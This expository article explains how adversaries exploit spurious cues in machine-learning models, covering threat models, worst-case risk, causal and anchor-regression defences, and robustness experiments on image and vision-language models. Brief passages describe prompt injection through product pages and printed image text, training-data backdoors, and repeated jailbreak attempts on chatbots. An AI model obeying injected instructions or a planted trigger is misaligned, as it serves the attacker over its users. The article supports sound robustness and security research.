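# How adversaries exploit the spurious cues that deployed AI models rely on

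## Spurious cues and the people who exploit them

A machine learning model learns from examples, and in almost any collection of examples some features, called spurious cues, correlate with the right answer without causing it. A model that relies on a spurious cue can do well in testing and badly later, when the cue no longer predicts the answer. Much of the research on this problem concerns cases where the correlation breaks by accident. But sellers, spammers and loan applicants also break it deliberately, by working out which cues the model responds to and supplying them.

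The standard laboratory case is a bird classifier. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land and trained a network to tell waterbirds, such as ducks and gulls, from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same images, 95 percent of each kind of bird appeared on its matching background in the training set, compared with half in the test set. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The network classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3 percent, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted by their frequency in training, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0 percent.

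Suppose that a trading site uses this classifier to block listings of protected waterbirds, and a seller photographs a duck in front of bamboo. Any buyer can see that it is a duck, but this combination was very rare in the classifier's training data. The 97.3 percent figure applies when such pictures are rare, and the seller has no reason to keep them rare. The seller can also search for an especially misleading background instead of using a typical land one. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested images of everyday objects and found a misleading background for 87.5 percent of foregrounds.

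Newer and much larger models still have this weakness. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, gave the same bird task to Qwen3-VL, a general model that handles images and text, and told it to ignore the background. The model scored 86.5 percent overall and 70.6 percent on the worst combination. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark of 124 spurious patterns in questions about real-world images, and even the best of the 15 vision-language models tested frequently relied on them.

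### How a model comes to rely on a cue

Some spurious cues exist in the world before anyone collects data. Ducks, for example, spend more time on water than sparrows do. Others arise from the way people gather the examples, which statisticians call selection bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photographer's signature that happens to be on every waterbird picture and on no landbird picture. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case, in which pneumonia detectors relied on the metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of disease.

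A core feature is the opposite of a spurious cue. It either determines the true answer or is tied to it by some fixed mechanism. For the birds, the core features include bill, feet and plumage. Which features count as core depends on the task. If the site's task were to identify where each photograph was taken, the water would be core and the bird would be the spurious cue.

The training images show both the bird and the background, so the network could in principle have used the bird. But standard training minimises the average error over the training examples, and the rule "water means waterbird" is already right for 95 percent of them, so training does little to push the network towards using the bird. A large network can memorise the remaining 240 exceptions, which would explain why Sagawa and colleagues' classifier got all of them right in training but did so badly on new ones. When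 Roder and Schweighofer removed the exceptions from the training data, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background under standard training fell from 74.9 to 33.4 percent.

Ease of learning matters as well. Neural networks tend to settle on simple rules before complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat it as a matter of cost. An idealised learner picks the rule that lets it describe the training labels in the fewest bits, and the expected cost of a rule, leaving out a constant, is

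$$L + N \cdot D$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A spurious cue typically has a small $L$ and a larger $D$; for the core feature it is the other way round. Setting the two costs equal shows when the core feature starts to win:

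$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{D_{\text{cue}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

As a hypothetical example, if the core rule needs 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the learner should rely on the cue until it has seen 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with an added misleading colour and a set of small watermarks, and found that real networks switched between features as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that, beyond some larger amount of data, a learner can start to rely on complicated cues too, such as a long list of watermarks that reveal where each image came from.

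LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. In their setting, the correct label depends on whether two particular inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone. A third input, the spurious cue, agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the cue are rare enough, the trained network is right on nearly every example where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on nearly every example where it doesn't. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if the cue were absent. With a fixed share of exceptions, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the cue. This second outcome should worry anyone who expects an adversary, because good accuracy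 may hide a cue that still affects the output.

### Shifts that happen and shifts that someone chooses

An adversary here is anyone who changes a model's inputs to get the output they want, whether or not the law forbids it. The duck seller may be breaking a rule, but a shopkeeper who rewrites a product description because a ranking model seems to rank certain phrasing higher probably is not.

An adversary changes the kind of error to expect from a model. In a natural shift, the data differs from the training data, but not because anyone is responding to the model. If the trading site opens in a region where people keep ducks on lawns, more photographs will show waterbirds on land, and the classifier will make more mistakes. In an adversarial shift, someone changes the data because of how the change affects the model's output. The share of ducks photographed on bamboo depends on the classifier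 in this way, and it will probably grow as sellers learn what works.

### Describing the adversary

Whether a model can withstand such people depends on what they can do. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge, resources and the changes they can make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew up a taxonomy of threat models in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because they thought their field had been defending classifiers in toy games that matched no real attacker. The taxonomy describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, permitted changes and the order in which attacker and defender act.

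An adversary may want a model to give one specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. The first kind of attack, called "targeted", is harder. An intruder who must pass for a particular employee needs a targeted attack, while someone streaming a pirated boxing match only needs the copyright filter to miss it.

An adversary may know everything about the model's internals and training data (a "white-box" attack), nothing about them (a "black-box" attack), or something in between, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls "gray-box". Many black-box adversaries have query access, so they can submit inputs and see the outputs. Common sense can replace much of the technical knowledge needed to exploit spurious cues. The seller can guess that a duck classifier might have learned to look for water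 without access to the model or its training data.

Gilmer and colleagues sort the permitted changes into five classes. The classes differ in whether the adversary must start from a given input and in what the change must preserve.

| Class of change | What the adversary may do | Example | The duck seller's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input so that a person sees no difference | A photograph with minute pixel changes that flip its label (a laboratory case) | Adjust the pixels of one photograph too slightly for anyone to notice |
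| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input visibly, as long as its content survives | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view match | Put bamboo behind the duck in that photograph |
| Non-suspicious input | Make any input that looks real to a person | An innocuous-sounding advertisement sets off a voice assistant | Submit any picture that passes for a genuine listing |
| Content-constrained input | Make any input that carries the required content or function | A spam email still delivers its advertisement | Photograph any duck, in any setting |
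| Unconstrained input | Make anything | A thief shows a stolen phone whatever will open its face lock | Upload any image at all |

The order of play matters. If the adversary commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them, but if the defender releases a model first, the model must withstand every method that an adversary might devise after studying it. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which each side keeps adjusting to the other.

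An adversary's budget is the most money, effort or tries they will use to change an output. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a vision system misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

### Why the change can be visible

Much of the research on fooling classifiers assumes that an attacker's change to an input must escape human notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker faces this constraint, and as of 2018 they had found no compelling example. Often nobody is watching, and sometimes the people watching are on the attacker's side, like the audience for a pirated match, who will put up with odd cropping to see the fight.

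An adversary who exploits a spurious cue can usually fall back on a visible change if an invisible one isn't possible, because changing the cue doesn't change the true answer. A photograph of a duck in front of bamboo is slightly unusual, but a person still sees a duck. The change can be visible without arousing suspicion because people attach no importance to the feature that sways the model. A subtle change still helps an adversary deny intent, and it may let a trick work for longer before anyone notices.

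Defences designed for invisible changes may therefore fail against visible ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence of the time for handwritten digits, which was built to withstand small changes to any pixel. They altered only the background pixels, away from the strokes of the digit, but by any amount. The digits stayed legible, and the defended model's accuracy under attack was zero. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed a median of six queries to find an error.

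### Three neighbouring problems

**Tiny optimised pixel changes.** In the best-known kind of attack on image classifiers, the attacker takes an image $x$ with true label $y$ and searches for the change $\delta$, with size below a limit $\epsilon$, that most increases the model's error $L(x+\delta, y)$. The change usually looks like faint noise and matches no feature a person could name. An adversary who exploits a spurious cue instead changes a recognisable feature, such as a background or a phrase, often by a large amount and often by hand. The distinction is not sharp, because models also use correlations in the data that humans do not perceive, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and some of the faint noise may be acting on those. Ye, Zheng and colleagues trace both reliance on spurious cues and vulnerability to tiny changes partly to simplicity bias, which favours easy cues and also leaves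 many examples so close to the boundary between classes that a slight change can alter the prediction.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by adding pictures that carry a small coloured patch and a false label. The trained model behaves normally until the patch appears in an input. Vassilev and colleagues note that such an attack generally requires control over both the training data and the later inputs. The duck seller, by contrast, controls only a photograph. After training, though, planted and unplanted cues differ mainly in how they arose. Steinmann and colleagues treat the patch as a deliberately planted spurious feature, and some cues that nobody planted work much like a backdoor. Vetting data suppliers for tampering therefore gives a company some protection against planted cues, but little against cues that an honest supplier passed on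 without noticing.

**Prompt injection.** Language models receive their instructions and their material as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in the material. For example, a product page might contain a line telling a shopping assistant to recommend that product. A seller who exploits a spurious cue gives no command, but changes the position of the listing or the tone of its description so that the assistant, still doing its assigned task, judges the product more favourably. The two methods can overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a text largely from how it sounds and not from the label that marks its source, so a successful injection may itself depend on a spurious cue.

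## Why a chosen change can do more harm than a random one

A model's error under a natural shift is a poor guide to its error under an adversarial one. Two definitions make the difference precise. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input and $y$ its true label, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average-case risk is the expected loss over inputs from a fixed distribution $Q$:

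$$R_{\text{avg}}(f, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Under a natural shift, $Q$ differs from the training distribution $P$. The worst-case risk also depends on $A(x)$, the set containing $x$ and every input that the adversary may submit in its place without changing the true answer.

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f, P) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

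Suppose $A(x)$ contains the same duck in front of a thousand backgrounds, and for every duck, ten of those backgrounds fool the classifier. The error is 1 percent if the background is picked uniformly at random, but 100 percent if the seller picks it. The average error over the permitted changes cannot exceed the maximum, so a natural shift that stays within those changes cannot do more harm than the adversary, and it usually does much less.

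Some of the theory takes the maximum over whole distributions instead of single inputs. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, define the robust risk as the highest average-case risk on any distribution in a feasible set. The two maxima are equal if the set contains exactly the distributions that the permitted changes can produce.

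*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise between the average and worst case, which is to train models to withstand most changes instead of all of them. Training against the worst case can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The compromise makes sense for random disturbances, but it is less reassuring against an adversary who can search for the remaining failures, since a classifier could meet a 99 percent standard and still fail on ten backgrounds in a thousand.

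### A toy example

In this invented example, two models sort inputs into two equally common classes. In training, a spurious cue matches the label 95 percent of the time and a core feature matches it 85 percent of the time. One model follows the cue and the other follows the core feature. The adversary can set the cue to any value but cannot change the core feature.

| Situation | Error of the cue-based model | Error of the core-based model |
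|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5% | 15% |
| Mild natural shift (the cue now matches 90% of the time) | 10% | 15% |
| An adversary sets the cue | 100% | 15% |

A company that tests both models under the natural shift will choose the cue-based one, which is the right choice on that evidence. The other model does better only when the cue's match rate falls below 85 percent.

Giving the model both the cue and the core feature doesn't help. If the two err independently, the cue is right in 77 percent of the cases where they disagree, so the most accurate rule for the training data always follows the cue. That rule makes the same decisions as the model that never saw the core feature.

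Real traffic mixes ordinary and adversarial inputs. Gilmer and colleagues note that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs whose cue an adversary has set. With the cue at its training match rate, the two models make equally many errors when

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.05 + \alpha \cdot 1 = 0.15, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{0.10}{0.95} \approx 10.5\%$$

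Above this share, the core-based model is better. After the natural shift, the cue-based model's ordinary error is 10 percent, and the break-even share drops to 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6 percent. The shift left the ranking of the two models unchanged but almost halved the share of adversaries the company can tolerate.

The calculation counts all errors equally. If an error on an adversarial input is weighted ten times as heavily as an ordinary one, the break-even share under training conditions falls from 10.5 to about 1.2 percent. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for real image classifiers. One defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time, and a second defended model was not the best choice however often attackers were present.

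### Choosing the direction

In the toy example, the adversary's advantage is that they know which way to push the cue. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured what such a choice is worth compared with random noise. Treat an input as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each number in the input, and let $r$ be its distance from the model's decision boundary. An adversary who heads straight for the boundary needs a change of size $r$. A random direction in a high-dimensional space runs almost parallel to the boundary, with only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length pointing across. Random noise must therefore have a size of about

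$$\sqrt{d}\cdot r$$

to change the answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so the noise must be nearly 400 times as large as the chosen change.

Even partial control gives an adversary a large advantage over random change. An adversary who can search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs a change of about $\sqrt{d/m}\cdot r$. With control over 1 percent of the dimensions, that is ten times the optimal change, compared with 400 times for a random one. Fawzi and colleagues proved these results for linear classifiers and extended them to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. Their estimates closely matched the behaviour of trained networks.

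The formula assumes that the adversary controls random dimensions, but a spurious cue such as the background is not random if the model has learned to rely on it. Controlling the background should therefore help the adversary more than the formula suggests. Natural shifts are not random noise either. Moving a classifier from lakes to farmland changes the cue it relies on, so the adversary's advantage over that kind of shift may be small.

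### Choosing what to submit

A model's average error is $\sum_g q_g e_g$, where $q_g$ is the share of inputs that are of kind $g$ and $e_g$ is the fraction of those the model gets wrong. A combination of bird and background that makes up 1 percent of photographs and has a 40 percent error rate adds only 0.4 percentage points to the average. An adversary can raise the share of such a rare kind, as the duck seller does. If a group of sellers submits only such photographs, the classifier errs on 40 percent of their listings.

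The same problem affects forecasts of rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a limited set of test queries to estimate the risks of deployments too large to test directly. The method works best if past queries are representative of future ones, which its developers hope is true for many kinds of risk. People who look for failures and share the ones they find make past queries less representative. Adversaries may be able to find even extremely rare failures. Gilmer and colleagues cite work on a synthetic dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one test input in a hundred million.

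An adversary can also choose which inputs receive a given kind of change. Suppose that a new background would flip the classifier's answer on 300 of a seller's 1,000 photographs. Changing the background in 100 photographs chosen at random would flip about 30 answers, while a seller who knows which photographs are vulnerable can change 100 of those and flip all 100. The seller might find the vulnerable ones by querying the classifier or by testing photographs on a surrogate model, which they train or download to stand in for the real one.

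Sometimes the adversary needn't alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for an error. They collected examples from users of a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise had fooled it with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. Any model that makes errors is open to this attack, and a defence that raises the error rate on ordinary inputs makes the attack easier.

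### Trying again

A natural test scores each input once, but an adversary who fails can often try again. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 2 percent, the adversary has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. That chance passes 50 percent at the 35th try and 95 percent at the 149th. The tries have to differ, because most classifiers return the same result for the same photograph every time.

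Retries also threaten models that ignore spurious cues. The core-based model in the toy example errs on 15 percent of inputs. If its errors on different ducks are independent, a seller who can try ten ducks has an 80 percent chance of getting at least one through.

The formula can overstate the danger, though, when $p$ is an average over inputs that differ in difficulty. The function $g(p) = 1-(1-p)^k$ is concave, which means that its graph bends downwards: its second derivative, $-k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}$, is never positive. Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average:

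$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p_i]\big)^k$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of success per try on input $i$. The left side is the true average success rate after $k$ tries on each input, and the right side is what the simple formula predicts from the average.

Suppose an adversary succeeds on a fifth of tries with 10 percent of photographs and never succeeds with the other 90 percent. The average success rate is 2 percent per try, but after 50 tries the adversary has succeeded on only 10 percent of photographs, instead of the 64 percent expected if every photograph had the same 2 percent chance per try. More tries will not help, because the remaining photographs are not vulnerable.

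Real attack data show this clustering. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts to make chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over requests, it shrank much more slowly for most models, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because a small fraction of requests had extremely low success rates. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 4 percent, about 5 percent of requests will still have failed every time after 500 tries, whereas the simple formula, applied to the 2 percent average, predicts 0.004 percent. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no requests with such low success rates. Every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, and the model's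 average success rate climbed faster than the power law.

Clustering protects the defender only if the adversary must use a particular input. If a seller has to list one specific photograph, it may never get through. But a seller who picks a new photograph at random for each try has a 2 percent chance each time, so the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is again 64 percent. A seller who knows which photographs are vulnerable can use just one of those and is almost certain to succeed within 50 tries.

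### Predictors that use only causes

Since the adversary gains by breaking the link between a feature and the label, an obvious response is to use features whose link they cannot break. The theory of causal prediction makes this precise. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a label that its direct causes determine together with some noise:

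$$Y = g(X_S, \varepsilon)$$

$X_S$ stands for all the direct causes of $Y$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them and has the same distribution everywhere. An intervention is a change that someone makes to a variable from outside the system. Interventions on other features do not change $g$ or $\varepsilon$, so the distribution of $Y$ given its causes stays the same.

A lender might predict repayment from income, which affects it, and from the applicant's phone, which is only correlated with it. An applicant can then raise their score by borrowing an expensive phone. But borrowing phones does not change the proportion of people at each income who repay, so a score based only on income is wrong about them as often as before. If applicants' incomes change, that score's overall error rate may change too, because repayment is harder to predict at some incomes than at others, but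 its error rate at each income stays the same.

The result requires the predictor to include every direct cause, because the invariance can fail if any are missing. It also requires that nobody intervene on the label itself, for instance by repaying the loan on the applicant's behalf. The basic version also assumes there is no hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded variable (such as family wealth) that affects both the label and one of the predictor's inputs.

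In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) consider any set of features for which the distribution of the label given those features is the same in every setting. They show that predicting from that set alone gives the lowest worst-case squared error of any predictor over distributions that preserve this invariance. The features needn't be causes of the label. A duck's plumage is an effect of its species, but it qualifies as long as the same plumage indicates the same species with the same probability in every setting.

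In the linear case, the invariant predictor's squared error equals the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2$, under every permitted distribution. Under one of those distributions, all the other features are noise unrelated to the label, so no predictor can have an error below $\sigma^2$. Every other predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least as large as the invariant predictor's.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that the invariance must also hold in the new setting, which nobody can check from training data. When there is an adversary, assuming invariance means assuming something about what the adversary can change. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) reports that using all the stable features is the most robust choice if the causal graph meets a certain condition, but that a smaller subset may do better in other cases.

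### What invariance costs

The core-based model in the toy example loses ten percentage points of accuracy under training conditions. In practice, too, relying only on core features can lose more accuracy than it gains when shifts are natural. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had a natural shift, such as a change in the population. They sorted the features by whether research supported a causal effect on the outcome. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the original setting and in the new one.

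Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal models had performed worst. Many non-causal features had kept almost exactly the same relationship to the outcome in the new setting, while several supposedly causal ones had not, so a model that dropped the non-causal features lost reliable information. In their own simulation, the model with all features performed best when nothing shifted, but the causal model performed best when the relationship between the non-causal features and the outcome changed sign.

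These findings are consistent. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and dispute only whether ordinary data meet its assumptions, and their own simulations also show that causal features do better only under a strong shift. But an adversary would aim for a reversed relationship, which was rare in their natural data. Their results are good evidence against restricting a model to causal features when no one has a reason to manipulate the others, but weak evidence about what happens when someone does.

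### Shifts of limited strength

Full invariance protects against changes of any size, and most adversaries have a budget. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for the ground in between. It needs an "anchor", a variable $A$ that comes from outside the system and makes the training data vary, such as the hospital or experimental batch behind each record. Let $r = Y - bX$ be the prediction error of a linear model with slope $b$, and let $r_A$ be the part of that error that the anchor predicts. Anchor regression chooses $b$ to minimise

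$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - r_A)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_A^2\big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. A larger $\gamma$ penalises errors that vary with the anchor. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the slope approaches the causal slope if the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the penalised error equals a worst-case risk, the highest squared error under any shift that runs in the same directions as the anchor's effects and is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strong as those effects were in training. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means assuming a limit on how strongly the adversary can shift the data.

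Their worked example shows the trade. In training, the anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

where $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. To give it a story, let $X$ be hours of tutoring, $Y$ an exam score, $H$ a pupil's unrecorded motivation and $A$ a voucher scheme that adds or removes an hour. One more hour truly adds one point. Ordinary least squares credits it with 1.67, because motivated pupils take more tutoring and also score higher for other reasons. Now replace the voucher with a shift of $t$ hours for everyone. The mean squared error of a model with slope $b$ works out as

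$$(1-b)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1$$

| Shift $t$ | Least squares ($b \approx 1.67$) | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ ($b \approx 1.29$) | Causal slope ($b = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (the strength seen in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 (the limit for $\gamma = 5$) | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal slope has the same error at every shift, but at training strength that error is 36 percent higher than the error of least squares. Anchor regression has a lower error than the causal slope until the shift reaches about 3.5 hours. In a natural test with shifts no stronger than those in training, least squares would perform best throughout.

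Evidence from hospitals suggests that the compromise can help with natural shifts. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applied anchor regression and a non-linear extension to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Both methods improved predictions notably, most for the databases least like the training data.

The guarantee covers only directions in which the anchor moved the training data, so an adversary has good reason to try others. Kostin and colleagues proved that existing robust methods, including anchor regression, are no longer the best available when shifts can take directions unseen in training. On gene-expression data, those methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from unseen environments. Kostin and colleagues instead optimize for the worst case over every causal model that the training data cannot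 rule out. If a defender can guess the direction, *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) offers a targeted version of anchor regression that adds protection in directions the defender picks.

The causal slope also predicts poorly under some shifts. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of $X$, the causal predictor did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift strength they tried.

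### When a natural-shift test is enough

A test on naturally shifted data does not understate the risk from a cue that the adversary cannot change. If a model relies on the date a government registry first recorded a company, and reads it directly from the registry, then $A(x)$ contains no input with a different date. The date may still be a bad feature, but a test on natural data will show how bad. However, the adversary could buy a company with a suitable date, so the defender has to check both whether the adversary can alter the input and whether they can choose a different one.

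The same goes for a cue that takes more effort to change than the change is worth. Gilmer and colleagues note that malware detectors can be useful despite their errors if they rely on features that are hard for an attacker to alter. In simulations, *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) found that the best cue-based classifier remained the best of its kind after people adapted to it, provided that the cue was much harder to change than the causal feature. When the cue was much easier to change, people changed it, it became a poor guide to the truth, and a different cue-based classifier became optimal. Cues can also become easier to change over time. Making a convincing new background for a photograph once took some skill, but image generators now do it in seconds.

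Finally, the cue may already vary as widely in nature as an adversary could make it vary. Training on such data does little to make a model rely on the cue. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe a case in which a feature's relationship to the label varies around zero from one setting to the next. In that case, the invariant predictor is at least as good as one trained on all features even on average, without an adversary.

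If only the test data vary this widely, the average error can still understate the damage an adversary could do. Suppose that in the toy example the cue matches the label half the time in the test data. The cue-based model then has an error of 50 percent and its rival 15 percent, so the test ranks the two models correctly. But an adversary could raise the cue-based model's error to 100 percent, and the company would see that figure only if it scored the inputs with a misleading cue separately.

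## Experiments that compare random and worst-case changes

Several research teams have measured how many more errors worst-case changes to a model's input cause than random ones. The teams use changes that do not affect the correct answer, such as tilting a photograph or rewording a question. They test the model on randomly selected changes, and then on the ones that cause the most errors. Both come from the same set of permitted changes, so any extra errors come from how the changes were selected.

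### Tilted and shifted photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 percent of the image size in each direction. Like the duck seller's background, tilt and position can change without changing the true answer. They are not spurious cues in the strict sense, because they carry little information about what a photograph shows.

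The team tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Their strongest adversary tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts, and succeeded if the network got any of them wrong. A weaker one tried ten random combinations and kept the one on which the network did worst.

| Accuracy on | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, trained on random changes | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, trained on random changes |
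|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 92.6% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| One random change | 60.9% | 90.9% | 63.4% | 68.6% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 20.1% | 79.9% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Worst of all 775 changes | 2.8% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 32.9% |

With standard training, the CIFAR-10 network's error is 39 percent under a random change and 97 percent under the worst one. Tilting a picture can push part of it out of the frame, but this lost information does not explain the result. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, the error under the worst change was still 93.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 84.6 percent on ImageNet.

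On CIFAR-10, a network trained on randomly tilted and shifted photographs does slightly better on randomly altered photographs than on unaltered ones, but for 41 percent of photographs, at least one of the 775 changes still produces an error. A company that ran only the random test would find nothing wrong. On ImageNet, the same training raised accuracy by five points under a random change but by only 1.5 points under the worst change, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points.

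The worst-of-ten results also provide a check on the simple retry formula. The standard CIFAR-10 network is right after 60.9 percent of random changes. If every photograph were equally vulnerable, the share that survived ten independent tries would be

$$0.609^{10} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percent. The real figure was 20.1 percent, because vulnerability is uneven, as it was for the chatbot requests. Engstrom and colleagues found this kind of unevenness when they counted the changes that fooled each image. Most images failed on only a small number, but a significant fraction failed on 20 percent or more. On ImageNet the formula is even further off, predicting 1 percent where the real figure was 47.8 percent.

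An adversary takes longer to fool a model when only some changes work, but this gave little lasting protection on CIFAR-10. Most of the photographs that the model classified correctly in all ten random tries were misclassified under at least one of the 775 changes.

Knowing the network's internals did not help the adversary find the worst rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues also tried the usual method for finding tiny pixel changes, which adjusts the input step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. After 200 steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 62.7 percent, slightly higher than under a single random change. The error rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary, so the method gets stuck at small peaks and misses the highest one. A defender who relied on this attack alone would conclude that the worst case was no worse than the average.

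Training on harder examples narrows the difference between accuracy under random and worst-case changes. Engstrom and colleagues made ten random versions of each training photograph and trained the network on the one it handled worst. Accuracy under the worst change rose to 69.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 52.8 percent on ImageNet. The ImageNet network lost no accuracy on unaltered photographs, although training took about six times as long. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) added a penalty for giving different outputs on the original and altered versions of an image. The penalty removed about a fifth of the remaining worst-case errors on CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

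### The same test on vision-language models

The classifiers in those experiments are small and old by current standards. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) ran a similar comparison on models that answer questions about images. They made 27 mild changes to each image, including shifts of up to 16 pixels, slight crops, rotations of 30 degrees either way and short printed texts, and recorded how often the model's answer changed.

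The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on 7 percent of the altered images, but 36 percent of the originals had at least one altered version that changed the answer. Vulnerability is uneven across images here too. If each of an image's 27 altered versions had a 7 percent chance of changing the answer, about 86 percent of the originals would have been affected.

Commercial models did no better on the simplest changes. On a sample of 560 images, a sideways shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8 percent of the time, and 19 percent of images had at least one shift that changed it. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7 and 17 percent. Printed text, such as an order to answer "No", affected 92 percent of images for GPT-4o, but adding such text is closer to prompt injection than to a harmless change in the picture.

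In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) used a similar set of changes to test whether larger models are more stable. Within each of three model families, the smallest model was the least vulnerable. The larger models were more accurate, except for the largest Qwen3-VL model, which did poorly under the team's scoring method. Their conclusion does not depend on that model.

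| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2) | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (4) | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL (32) | 44.1% | 54.7% |
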